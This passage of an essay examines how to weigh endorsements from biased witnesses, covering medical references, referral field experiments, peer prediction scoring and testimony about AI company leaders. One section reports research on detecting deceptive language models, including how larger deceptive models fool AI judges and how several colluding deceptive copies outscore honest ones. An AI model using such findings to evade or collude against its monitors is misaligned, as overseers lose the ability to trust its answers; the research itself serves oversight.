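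Kadlec's insurer paid $7.5 million to settle the family's claim, then joined Kadlec in suing the partners and the Louisiana hospital. A jury awarded them $8.24 million, before a reduction for Dr Berry's share of the blame. The appeals court upheld the finding against Dr Dennis and Dr Preau because their references were false. But it reversed the judgment against the hospital, because the hospital's letter had not praised Dr Berry and the judges did not think Louisiana law obliged an employer to volunteer bad news about a former employee.

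The two partners had excellent access. They had worked with Dr Berry, knew about the drugs, and were vouching for exactly what Kadlec cared about. Kadlec would have done better with a reference from a stranger, who would have had nothing to say about him. It is less clear why the partners wrote the letters. Kadlec argued that they had a financial interest, but the court thought the doctors had the stronger case on that point. They may have felt sorry for him, or wanted him to find work elsewhere. Whatever they gained, the danger would fall on patients in another hospital, and they may have thought it unlikely that anyone would trace it back to them.

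The judges also explained that an employer might prefer to say nothing because a bad reference risks a defamation lawsuit, and even a true statement may be expensive to defend. After this decision, someone in Louisiana who gives a falsely good reference risks a lawsuit too. The safest course is to confirm only the dates of employment, so the ruling discourages false praise without encouraging employers to give warnings.

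Lakeview had answered fully about the other thirteen doctors, so its short letter about Dr Berry could have been a useful clue, but Kadlec saw only that letter. The employee who drafted it said that it followed one of the hospital's standard forms, and if most hospitals routinely send such letters, an employer learns very little from receiving one. Kadlec could still have telephoned and asked directly whether Lakeview would have Dr Berry back, and a refusal to answer would have been harder to blame on a heavy workload.

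### Does a motive prove anything?

The chief executive's supporters might object that this is unfair to them. Many people with something to gain tell the truth, and a manager's stock options don't show that what he says is false. Someone who dismisses a claim because of who made it is avoiding the argument.

A motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. If a mother says her son was at home on the night of a burglary, the police may reason that she would say so whether or not it was true. Her statement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it shouldn't make them more suspicious of her son. A board makes this mistake if it is 50% confident that someone is trustworthy, receives a letter vouching for them from staff with large shareholdings, and lowers its confidence to 40% because it finds the letter self-serving.

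An exception arises when untrustworthy leaders are more likely than others to give their staff a motive to vouch. If companies that falsify their accounts do hand out more stock options, an unusually generous grant is some evidence against the managers who made it. The grant would count against them just as much if the staff had never signed anything.

The objection is also stronger against a general discount than against a judgement about one person. The figures for executives, option-holders and doctors are averages, and an individual may be much more scrupulous. A board can sometimes find out whether this is so. A manager who once warned the directors about a failing product, when his own bonus depended on it, has shown that he will speak against his interest, so his threshold is probably higher than his shareholding would suggest. Critics and rivals pose the opposite problem, because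 they may gain by finding fault.

People with a stake in the outcome can also make claims that others can check. If the partner who lent the money tells the director that the chief executive reported a £2 million loss to the auditors on the day she discovered it, the director can ask the auditors. The partner's motive gives the director a reason to check, but once she has the auditors' dated record, it no longer matters why he told her.

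## Rewarding accurate endorsements and penalising false ones

The director could ring the auditors about the £2 million loss, but nobody keeps a dated record of whether the chief executive is honest when honesty would harm her own interests. For that, the director depends on colleagues who may be biased. The director could try to change what those colleagues gain by praising the chief executive. Under the vouching rule, a heavier penalty for mistakes makes a colleague more selective about endorsing someone. Paying a bonus for accurate endorsements instead of a flat fee has a similar effect.

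A reward can only draw out knowledge that colleagues already have, and economists have run field experiments to find out how much they have. These experiments have to account for the fact that someone who earns a bonus when a friend does well can either choose a friend who is likely to do well, or choose anybody and then make sure that person performs. A lender may be happy with either, but a board that wants to know what its chief executive is like learns only from the endorser's choice.

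### Choosing borrowers or chasing them

In *Referrals*, Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) separated the two effects with the help of a South African lender. Between February 2008 and July 2009, the lender gave 4,408 borrowers a card to pass to a friend and promised them a bonus of 100 rand (about $12). For a random half of the borrowers, the bonus depended on the lender approving the friend's loan. For the rest, it depended on the friend repaying on time. The lender got 430 cards back and approved 245 of the friends.

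It then telephoned the people who had referred them and offered some of them new terms they had not expected. A random half of those whose bonus depended on repayment could have the money at once. They had had a financial reason to choose carefully, but now had none to press the friend to repay. A random half of those who had earned the approval bonus could earn another 100 rand if the friend repaid. This gave them a reason to press for repayment, though they had had no such reason to choose carefully.

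The table gives the share of loans that the lender eventually wrote off.

| After the telephone call | Chose a friend expecting a bonus for approval | Chose a friend expecting a bonus for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus depends on repayment | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| A bonus depends on repayment | 4.7% | 9.2% |

When Bryan and colleagues pooled the groups, giving people a reason to press their friends to repay cut write-offs by about 10 percentage points. The bonus was too small to have had this effect if people had just handed it to their friends, so they probably used social pressure. Giving people a reason to choose carefully whom they referred appeared to raise write-offs by 4 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

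The borrowers may still have known something about their friends. The estimate is imprecise, and careful choice could have reduced write-offs by as much as 4 points. People expecting a repayment bonus also referred fewer relatives and more workmates and fellow churchgoers, which suggests they were trying to choose well. South Africa has good credit records, so the lender may already have known whatever the borrowers knew.

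The lender approved 55% of the friends, compared with about 23% of walk-in applicants. The higher rate may reflect similar finances among friends rather than good judgement, since the lender had already approved everyone who received a card.

Endorsers with money at stake can thus make their own endorsements come true. That helps a lender whose customers live near one another, but it would not have helped the hospital that hired Dr Berry, because his former partners were too far away to monitor him.

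### Recruits for a puzzle

In *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, Beaman and Magruder (2012) paid 561 men in Kolkata 135 rupees each, more than a typical day's income, to solve four colour puzzles against the clock. They then offered each man a further payment to return with a male friend or relative who would be good at the task. Some men would get a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees. Others would get 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees, depending on how the recruit performed.

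When a pair arrived, the researchers told both men that the referrer would receive the full bonus whatever happened. The recruit then had no reason to try harder for his friend's sake, and the friend had no reason to bribe him. If the bonus improved recruits' scores, it must have changed whom the referrers chose.

Men offered the larger bonus were about 8 percentage points more likely than men on fixed fees to bring a workmate, and about 7 points less likely to bring a relative. On average, their recruits did no better. The larger bonus led to better recruits only among men who had solved the puzzles well themselves. Each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in a man's own score increased the bonus's effect on his recruit's score by about 0.37 standard deviations.

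Beaman and Magruder also asked the men to predict how many of the four puzzles their recruits would solve. The average guess was an optimistic 3.5. Good solvers who predicted higher scores did bring better recruits, but weak solvers' predictions were unrelated to how well their recruits did. The weak solvers may also have known fewer talented people, but part of the problem seems to be that they couldn't identify them. They responded to the money by recruiting fewer relatives, but still couldn't tell which of their workmates would do well.

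The good solvers had the knowledge but did not use it when they were paid a flat fee. A board that copied this scheme would therefore need to find colleagues who can judge the matter well and pay them for accuracy. Such colleagues are easier to find for puzzles than for honesty, which even close colleagues judge poorly.

### Workers recommended for nothing

People sometimes share what they know without a bonus. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) hired low-wage workers in the Philippines through the freelance site oDesk (now Upwork) and asked them to recommend others, without offering payment for recommendations. The researchers then hired every applicant who asked for $3 an hour or less, with or without a recommendation.

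Hiring everyone mattered because an employer's choices can hide the value of a referral, and someone who studied only the employees could easily conclude that referrals were worthless. In this experiment, applicants with a referral submitted their work about 15 percentage points more often than applicants without one. Pallais and Sands simulated an employer who knew this and hired the most promising half of the applicants. This employer would hire most of the applicants with referrals but only the most promising 9% of the others, which would shrink the gap between the two groups of employees to 3 points.

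The job was to visit a website every other day for twelve days and answer questions about flights. The researchers told some workers that the person who had recommended them would receive daily reports on their performance, and hinted to that person that a promotion might depend on it. They told others that their referrers would never see the results. This second group still submitted work 13 percentage points more often than workers without referrals, and monitoring by the referrer made no clear difference.

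Four months later the researchers offered all these workers a new job under another company's name, without contacting the referrers. J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market* reports that 173 workers with referrals and 92 without accepted. Those with referrals submitted work on 76% of days, compared with about 66% for those without. The workers' CVs did not explain the gap, so the referrers had known something about the people they referred that an employer could not learn from a CV.

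However, the referrers had not known much. Whether a worker had a referral explained only about 1% of the variation in who submitted work. People recommended by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did less well than workers with no referral. As in Kolkata, the best endorsements came from people who were good at the work.

In a separate experiment, 282 referrers and the 282 people they had recommended wrote advertising slogans in pairs. The recommended workers did much better with their own referrer than with someone else's. A reference from a close collaborator may therefore accurately describe how well a worker does with that collaborator but overstate how well she will do with anyone else.

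These results differ sharply from those of Bryan and colleagues, whose borrowers were effective at pressing friends to repay but no better at choosing whom to refer. An endorser's knowledge is most useful when the listener has no records of their own, which most likely explains the difference. The South African lender could already look up applicants' credit histories, whereas an employer can tell little from an oDesk profile about whether someone will turn up every other day.

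### Neighbours with a grant at stake

Endorsers often want the person they endorse to receive something. The strongest test of whether paying for accuracy can counter this comes from Amravati, a city in western India. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, to rank their neighbours by how much each would gain from extra money. The owners were in groups of about five. The researchers then gave a random third of them $100 grants and followed everyone's profits.

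The neighbours knew a good deal about which owners would profit most from a grant. A $100 grant raised monthly profits by about $9.40 on average, but by $24 to $30 for owners their neighbours had ranked in the top third. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced these findings and found one minor coding error that did not alter the conclusions.

The researchers had told half of the owners that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that the rankings would help decide who got a grant. A 2020 draft by Hussam and colleagues reports that the correlation between rankings and true outcomes was 24% to 35% lower when grants were at stake. Owners in the grant group favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. They knew as much as the other group, so the difference measures how much their interests affected their reports.

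Some owners were also paid for truthful answers. Payment doubled the predictive power of their reports about others and reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but had little effect on their reports about themselves. Announcing the rankings in front of neighbours had less consistent effects. In the draft, it doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake but had no effect when grants were. However, according to a 2022 summary of *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, both public reporting and payment helped.

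The researchers calculated these payments from the rankings alone, comparing each ranking with what the other neighbours had reported, so nobody could have raised a payment by helping a neighbour's business afterwards. It is impossible to observe what a particular tailor would have earned without her grant, so the researchers had no true answer to check the rankings against and little alternative to this method.

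### Scoring one report against another

Peer prediction pays or scores people by how well their reports predict other people's reports. The obvious method, paying two people when they agree, can reward dishonesty.

Suppose a board asks two managers, Lena and Marc, for their private impressions of a chief executive. In 100 such cases, using invented numbers, both managers have a good impression in 60, both have a bad one in 10, only Lena has a bad one in 15, and only Marc does in 15. A manager with a good impression can therefore expect an 80% chance (60/75) that the other shares it. A manager with a bad impression should still expect a 60% chance (15/25) that the other has a good one.

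Now suppose the board pays Marc and Lena only for agreeing, and Marc has a bad impression of the chief executive. If Lena is honest, he has a 40% chance of matching her report if he gives his real impression and a 60% chance if he praises the chief executive. So he praises the chief executive, and the board never hears about his doubts.

Economists found a way round this in 2005. The board treats each report as a forecast of the other one. If Marc reports a good impression, the board records a forecast of 80% that Lena will too. If he reports a bad one, it records a forecast of 60%. It then pays him according to how accurate the forecast was, using a rule under which nobody can expect to gain by giving a forecast he doesn't believe. One such rule pays, in pounds,

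100 × (1 − error²)

where the error is the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a good report from Lena as 1 and a bad one as 0. If Marc reports a good impression and so does Lena, the error is 0.2 and he gets £96.

| Marc reports | Pay if Lena reports good | Pay if Lena reports bad | Average pay if his impression is good | Average pay if his impression is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
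| Good | £96 | £36 | £84 | £72 |
| Bad | £84 | £64 | £80 | £76 |

If Lena is honest, Marc earns £4 more on average by being honest too, whichever impression he has, and the same is true of Lena if Marc is honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But if Marc expects the chief executive to reward his praise with more than £4, the board will have to multiply all the payments.

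### Agreeing on nothing

Honesty is one of several equilibria. If Marc thinks Lena will praise the chief executive whatever her impression, he gets £96 for giving praise and £84 for reporting a bad impression, so he gives praise whatever his own impression. They each collect £96 every time, whereas two honest managers would average £82. They don't need to conspire, because each only has to expect the other to give praise. Always reporting a bad impression is also an equilibrium if each expects the other to do it, and it pays them £64 each.

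The method also requires the board to know the 80% and the 60% in advance. Waggoner and Chen observe in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that existing methods all need some such assumption, either about what the organiser knows about the participants or about how the participants' information is related.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced a scoring method that doesn't need the advance knowledge. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than people predicted. If staff predict on average that 20% of them will report a bad impression, and 30% do, that answer scores well even though most people disagree with it.

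To see why this favours honesty, take Marc's bad impression again, in a large company with the same probabilities. He expects 40% of his colleagues to share it. He also expects the 60% who don't share it to predict that only 20% will report it, and the 40% who do to predict 40%, which makes an average prediction of 28%. So he expects bad impressions to be more common than people predict, and does best by reporting his. Someone with a good impression expects 80% of colleagues to share it and an average prediction of 76%, so she does best by reporting hers. (The real scores use logarithms, but the reasoning is the same.)

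If everyone praised the chief executive and predicted that everyone would, praise would be exactly as common as predicted, so this empty agreement would earn nothing. Some collusion would still work, because staff who all agreed to report the opposite of what they thought would score as well as honest staff.

Prelec's method needs a large group. In Amravati, Hussam and colleagues used a later version, the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which works with small groups. Few of the tailors and grocers are likely to have worked through the formula, and some may have responded just to being told that honesty would pay. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many methods proposed since Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

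All these methods reward people for reporting impressions they share, which may not be what the board wants to know. Suppose Lena and Marc have each seen a few of the chief executive's reports to the board, and have both watched her answer questions at the same weekly meeting. They have identical impressions of the meeting, but somewhat different impressions of the reports because they saw different ones. If each expects the other to describe her manner at the meeting, each earns more by doing the same, and the board doesn't learn what they know about the reports.

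The organiser can reduce this risk by choosing whom to compare people with. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023) proposes a market in which people make forecasts in turn and most are scored against the final forecast. That forecast can stand in for the truth if the person making it has enough independent information. A board could similarly score its managers against a former finance director who had read all the reports but never attended the meetings.

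### Scoring language models without an answer key

AI developers have the same difficulty as the researchers in Amravati when nobody available can check a model's answers. An AI judge can grade them, but a more capable model may be able to fool it. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried peer prediction instead.

Several models answer the same question. A further model, which the researchers call the expert, estimates how likely one model was to give the answer it gave. The expert then reads another model's answer and makes the estimate again. The model whose answer it has just read receives the score

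log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

If reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is about 0.92 (using natural logarithms). If a misleading answer lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is about −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models and averages the results. It never uses the correct answer, and the expert doesn't need to be able to work it out. An answer that the expert already expected scores zero, so Lena and Marc's trick of always praising would not work.

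Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. In one experiment they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

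Qiu and colleagues also tested whether peer prediction scores could separate honest models from deceptive ones. They instructed some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to deceive. AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked with a size gap of more than 100 times, and tended to work better as the gap grew. They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies more on a witness than a capable juror who can work out most of the case unaided, so an honest witness helps the weak juror more and a lying one does more damage.

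The results vary widely between pairs of models. When a model with 360 million parameters acted as expert for two copies of a model with 3 billion, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions, so the higher score on a single question has a likelihood ratio of about 4 in favour of that copy being the honest one. When a model with 7 billion parameters acted as expert for two copies of itself, the honest copy scored higher on 53% of questions, a ratio of only 1.1. For one pairing it did so on 44%, which made the higher score weak evidence that a copy was the liar.

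Peer prediction is also a poor substitute for a judge that is good enough to mark the work. With the largest expert, of 7 billion parameters, peer prediction scores had a correlation of −0.16 with whether answers were correct, compared with 0.24 for the grades of an AI judge of the same size. The results also varied by subject. Across topics, the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

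Most of the deceptive models were instructed to deceive, which may be easier to detect than deception a model has learned. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human approval, and found the same pattern. But all the models are small or old by current standards. They used the largest, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, only to test whether stronger models score higher.

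### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. The proof assumes that all the models, including the expert, have the same beliefs about how one model's answer is related to another's. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a weaker version for models whose beliefs differ. The weaker version requires many models and many experts, limits on how far they disagree, and beliefs drawn independently from the same population.

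Real models may not satisfy the last condition, because developers train them on much of the same material. Adding ten models from one family to the pool would be like asking ten managers who had all attended the same meeting. If the models had all learned the same mistake, an answer containing it would help the expert predict the other models' answers, and would score well.

The proofs also apply to models that are trying to maximise their scores. When Qiu and colleagues used the scores only to evaluate models, the models were not trying to do this. The scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones, but that is an experimental finding and does not follow from the theory.

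The proofs also do not rule out collusion, since they consider only what one model gains by deceiving while the rest are honest. In a test with four copies of a model and an expert of nearly the same size, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. A much smaller expert did better, in that a deceptive copy would generally have raised its own score by switching to honesty, even when three of the four copies were deceptive. But in that case, comparing the copies' scores with one another gave inconsistent results, and a developer choosing between models has to make that comparison. The developer would need some other reason to believe that most of the models were honest before relying on the scores to find the deceptive ones.

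## Colleagues' testimony about the heads of AI companies

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take him back.

Altman's colleagues have since testified about him under oath, talked to reporters and, in several cases, started competing companies. An earlier group had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now attracts similar praise and suspicion. The public evidence can't settle either man's character, but an outsider can ask how likely each piece of testimony would be if the man were trustworthy, and how likely if he were not.

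### What OpenAI's staff vouched for

Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reports that more than 500 of roughly 770 employees signed the letter at first. The number later passed 700, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned.

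The OpenAI employees' letter was more a complaint about the board than a reference for Altman. The directors had accused him of not being consistently candid with them. Most signatories had probably not seen what he told the board, and the directors had explained very little about the accusation.

The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail unless Altman came back. Employees therefore stood to gain from his return whether or not he had misled anyone.

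Fortune (2023) also reported that Microsoft's chief executive had guaranteed a job to anyone who left, which made threatening to resign less risky than it looked. Even so, few employees seem to have wanted to move there. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) describes interviews in which current and former staff told Business Insider that they disliked Microsoft's culture and feared losing money by moving. Wccftech, summarising the same interviews, reports that some had felt pressure to sign the letter.

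Many people probably signed for better reasons. The directors had removed a popular leader at the height of the company's success, and an employee might reasonably have doubted their judgement or feared for her colleagues' jobs. One director later testified under oath that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, another director, Helen Toner, replied that this could be consistent with its mission. She was presumably thinking of the company's charter, which puts humanity's interests first. But anyone who cared about the company's work and thought it was doing good had a sincere reason to sign after hearing her reply.

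These reasons would have applied whether or not Altman had been candid with the board. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee would sign with probability 0.95 if he had been candid and 0.9 if he had not. One signature then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If seven hundred correlated signatures count as roughly three independent ones, they raise an outsider's confidence in his candour from 50% to about 54%. The letter is much stronger evidence that the staff wanted to keep working for him, but the directors' complaint was about his candour.

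### The director who signed

One signatory, OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Before the vote, he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. At a trial in 2026, he said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

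Outsiders usually have to guess whether someone who distrusted a leader would have signed a letter like this anyway, but at least one person who distrusted Altman did. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, may be another. She supplied much of the material for the memo and also signed the letter. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that lawyers attacking Altman's credibility at the same trial cited her testimony.

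The memo also had weaknesses, which Sutskever discussed under oath in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In one passage, Sutskever claimed that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. (Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.) Sutskever also didn't speak to several other people whose experiences he described. He said that it had not occurred to him to do so, and that he had fully believed Murati.

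A board that heard from both Murati and Sutskever could easily have thought it had two witnesses. Suppose each one's criticism had a likelihood ratio of 1/4. A director who started with 50% confidence in Altman should have dropped to about 6% if the criticisms were independent, but only to 20% if Sutskever was just repeating what Murati had told him.

The right answer was probably somewhere in between, because Sutskever also described things he had experienced himself. He said Altman had told him and a senior colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Sutskever had perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's own lawyer objected before he could answer.

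Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". This may have been prudent, but it meant Altman had no chance to correct any mistakes. Sutskever said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". When the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one disputed episode, he said no.

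Sutskever's financial interests make it more likely that he was sincere. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he could lose a great deal if his testimony damaged the company. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he now runs a competing AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

### Lawyers and a jury

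After Altman returned, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, led a special committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not concerns about safety or the company's finances, and that his conduct did not require the board to remove him.

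The lawyers had better access than almost any colleague because they could read documents and question people on both sides. Outsiders got only a short summary, so they have to trust the directors who published it. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The announced findings also leave the original question partly open, since trust can break down because a chief executive misleads directors or because they wrongly suspect him, and conduct that doesn't require dismissal may still be less than candid.

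The trial arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused Altman of betraying its charitable purpose. Toner testified that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than on a single event. Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Axios reported that Musk's lawyers also pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman held a stake.

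Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying under oath, so they risk more by lying than people who sign a letter or talk to a reporter. But witnesses often disagree honestly about what someone said and meant. In *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reports that the jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits. They therefore never decided which witnesses to believe, and their verdict is almost no evidence about Sam Altman's honesty.

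### A hundred interviews

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the investigation drew on memos by Sutskever, Amodei and others that the reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz say they talked to more than a hundred people close to Altman and found no single piece of conclusive evidence against him. Farrow says most of their sources felt they could not rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things.

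Some of the examples are trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he had probably been joking. Other examples are serious, such as an allegation that he deceived directors and executives about the safety testing a product needed. People also told the reporters that OpenAI's leaders had once considered having world powers bid against one another for its technology. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered, and nothing came of it.

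Altman called the New Yorker article "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. Information Age reports that he also admitted to many mistakes and described himself as "conflict-averse". The reporters interviewed many people who defended him. Some of his critics thought he was dangerous, while others thought he was only a bad manager. Farrow leaned towards a less sinister explanation, that Altman wants to please people and has begun to reckon with the consequences.

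The main complaint is that Altman tells different people different things, depending on what they want to hear. Someone who has only talked to him alone can't detect this, however long they have known him, because they hear one consistent story and leave feeling that he shares their concerns, whether or not he does. Their warm praise is therefore little evidence against the complaint, since they would be about equally likely to give it if the complaint were true. Two colleagues who have compared notes are better witnesses than either alone, and reporters who compare a hundred accounts may find something that no single colleague could have seen.

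But people who compare notes can start to interpret events the same way. Many of the sources had worked together and lived through the same crisis, and after 2023 all of them knew what the board had accused Altman of. Someone who shrugged off a vague answer at the time might later remember it as a lie. A chief executive also has honest reasons to talk differently to investors, engineers and governments.

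Anyone who has run a large company through a public fight will have critics, so a hundred interviews about another chief executive would help to show how unusual these complaints are. Farrow offered a rough comparison when he said he had never worked on a story in which one concern was so prevalent, but this is only one reporter's impression. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a book by another journalist, Kevin Roose, in which many former colleagues make the same complaint about Altman, though Roose may well have talked to some of the same people.

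### Critics who became competitors

Several of Altman's critics now gain if people distrust OpenAI. Amodei, whom VandeHei describes as deeply distrusting Altman, runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Musk has his own AI company, and OpenAI dismisses his accusations as sour grapes. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that management had not given his team the resources it had promised. He joined Anthropic the same month, as Fortune (2024) reported.

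The date of a criticism helps an outsider judge it. Amodei wrote his notes while he still worked at OpenAI, so he could not have written them to win customers for Anthropic. But colleagues can be rivals inside a company too. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. He blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever later said that he did not know the conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright.

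In October 2023, Toner published an article that praised Anthropic. On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, remembered Toner as its strongest supporter, though he did not know whether she or Anthropic had raised it first. She may have sincerely thought that Anthropic would run OpenAI more safely, but that belief might also have made her readier to believe criticism of Altman. Unlike Amodei, she had no company to promote, and she lost her board seat over the affair.

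### The colleagues who followed Amodei

Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. The six who joined Dario Amodei endorsed him, in a sense, by leaving. They had worked closely with him, and they gave up good positions at a leading laboratory for a company that had no product. Misjudging him would have hurt them badly, so they had a strong reason to judge him correctly.

However, they did not decide independently. They knew one another well, and one of them, Daniela Amodei, is his sister. Their decision may also reflect agreement with his ideas about AI more than confidence in his character. Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. Their trust in him as a co-founder also doesn't show that he will be candid with regulators or the public, just as members of a cement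 cartel can trust one another while overcharging their customers.

Their departure isn't equally strong evidence against Altman, because people may leave a leader they consider honest over a disagreement about strategy. Later resignations from OpenAI also can't all be counted the same way, because people left for different reasons. Leike complained of a broken promise, but Sutskever said under oath that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

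If Anthropic's founders stay together, that is weaker evidence that Amodei is trustworthy now than it was at the beginning. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and reached a market value of $1.35 trillion. Amodei's fortune has passed $25 billion. A co-founder with a large holding has good reason to stay whether or not she still trusts him. Outsiders would learn more if she resigned and explained why than if she stayed another year.

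Anthropic's ordinary employees, of whom there are about 5,300, also have a lot at stake. Their average holding was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price. If news of misconduct cut the price by 10%, the average employee would lose at least $4 million on paper. An employee who praises Amodei in public is therefore in much the same position as the OpenAI staff who were waiting to sell their shares. But having sold $40 million worth of shares can make someone freer to annoy a former boss, so what Anthropic's early staff say in a few years may be better evidence than what they say today.

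Amodei also asks for endorsements. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why, hoping they will copy the practice. She has not worked at Anthropic yet, so she can report only its reputation. However, she names a particular practice, and a rival or a reporter can check whether Anthropic follows it.

### A promise that may not have been one

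Critics of Anthropic argue that its staff trust their leaders too much. As one of their main examples, they say that Amodei led at least two early investors to believe that Anthropic would release a powerful model only after a competitor had released one as good. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on its competitors' models. Some employees have replied that the company never made an explicit commitment, and that holding back was just a rough priority at the time.

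If several people got the same impression from separate conversations, it is unlikely that one of them misheard. But Amodei could have given that impression by making a promise he later broke, describing a plan he later changed, or speaking carelessly, and it is hard to tell which from testimony about the impression. On Hawley's account, trustworthiness here depends on whether he made a commitment, so a dated email would be better evidence than another investor's memory. The critics reply that even carelessness matters when someone is raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

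They also accuse Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety policy and lobbying to soften laws that it appeared to support. Amodei responds to such doubts by saying that the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In one public case, in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to launch autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance, and the US government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. A leader who cared only about money would have been less likely to refuse, though the refusal may also have helped Anthropic attract staff and customers.

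Employees who defend Amodei say he answers difficult questions in meetings and on the company's internal chat, and they find his answers convincing. Critics point out that a leader who was good at reassuring clever people would convince them whether or not he deserved their trust. Altman's former colleagues describe the same problem. At both companies, an employee who felt reassured after talking to the chief executive has learned little about his trustworthiness unless she later compared what he said with what he did.

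The critics therefore suggest that employees write down in advance what would make them resign. This is sensible whatever one thinks of Amodei, because it stops people from lowering their standards a little each time something goes wrong or the share price rises. The critics have biases too. Someone who thinks nobody should build such powerful AI will probably find fault with any company that does, so their criticism is weaker evidence than criticism from someone who expected to approve.

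### Speaking, leaving and keeping quiet

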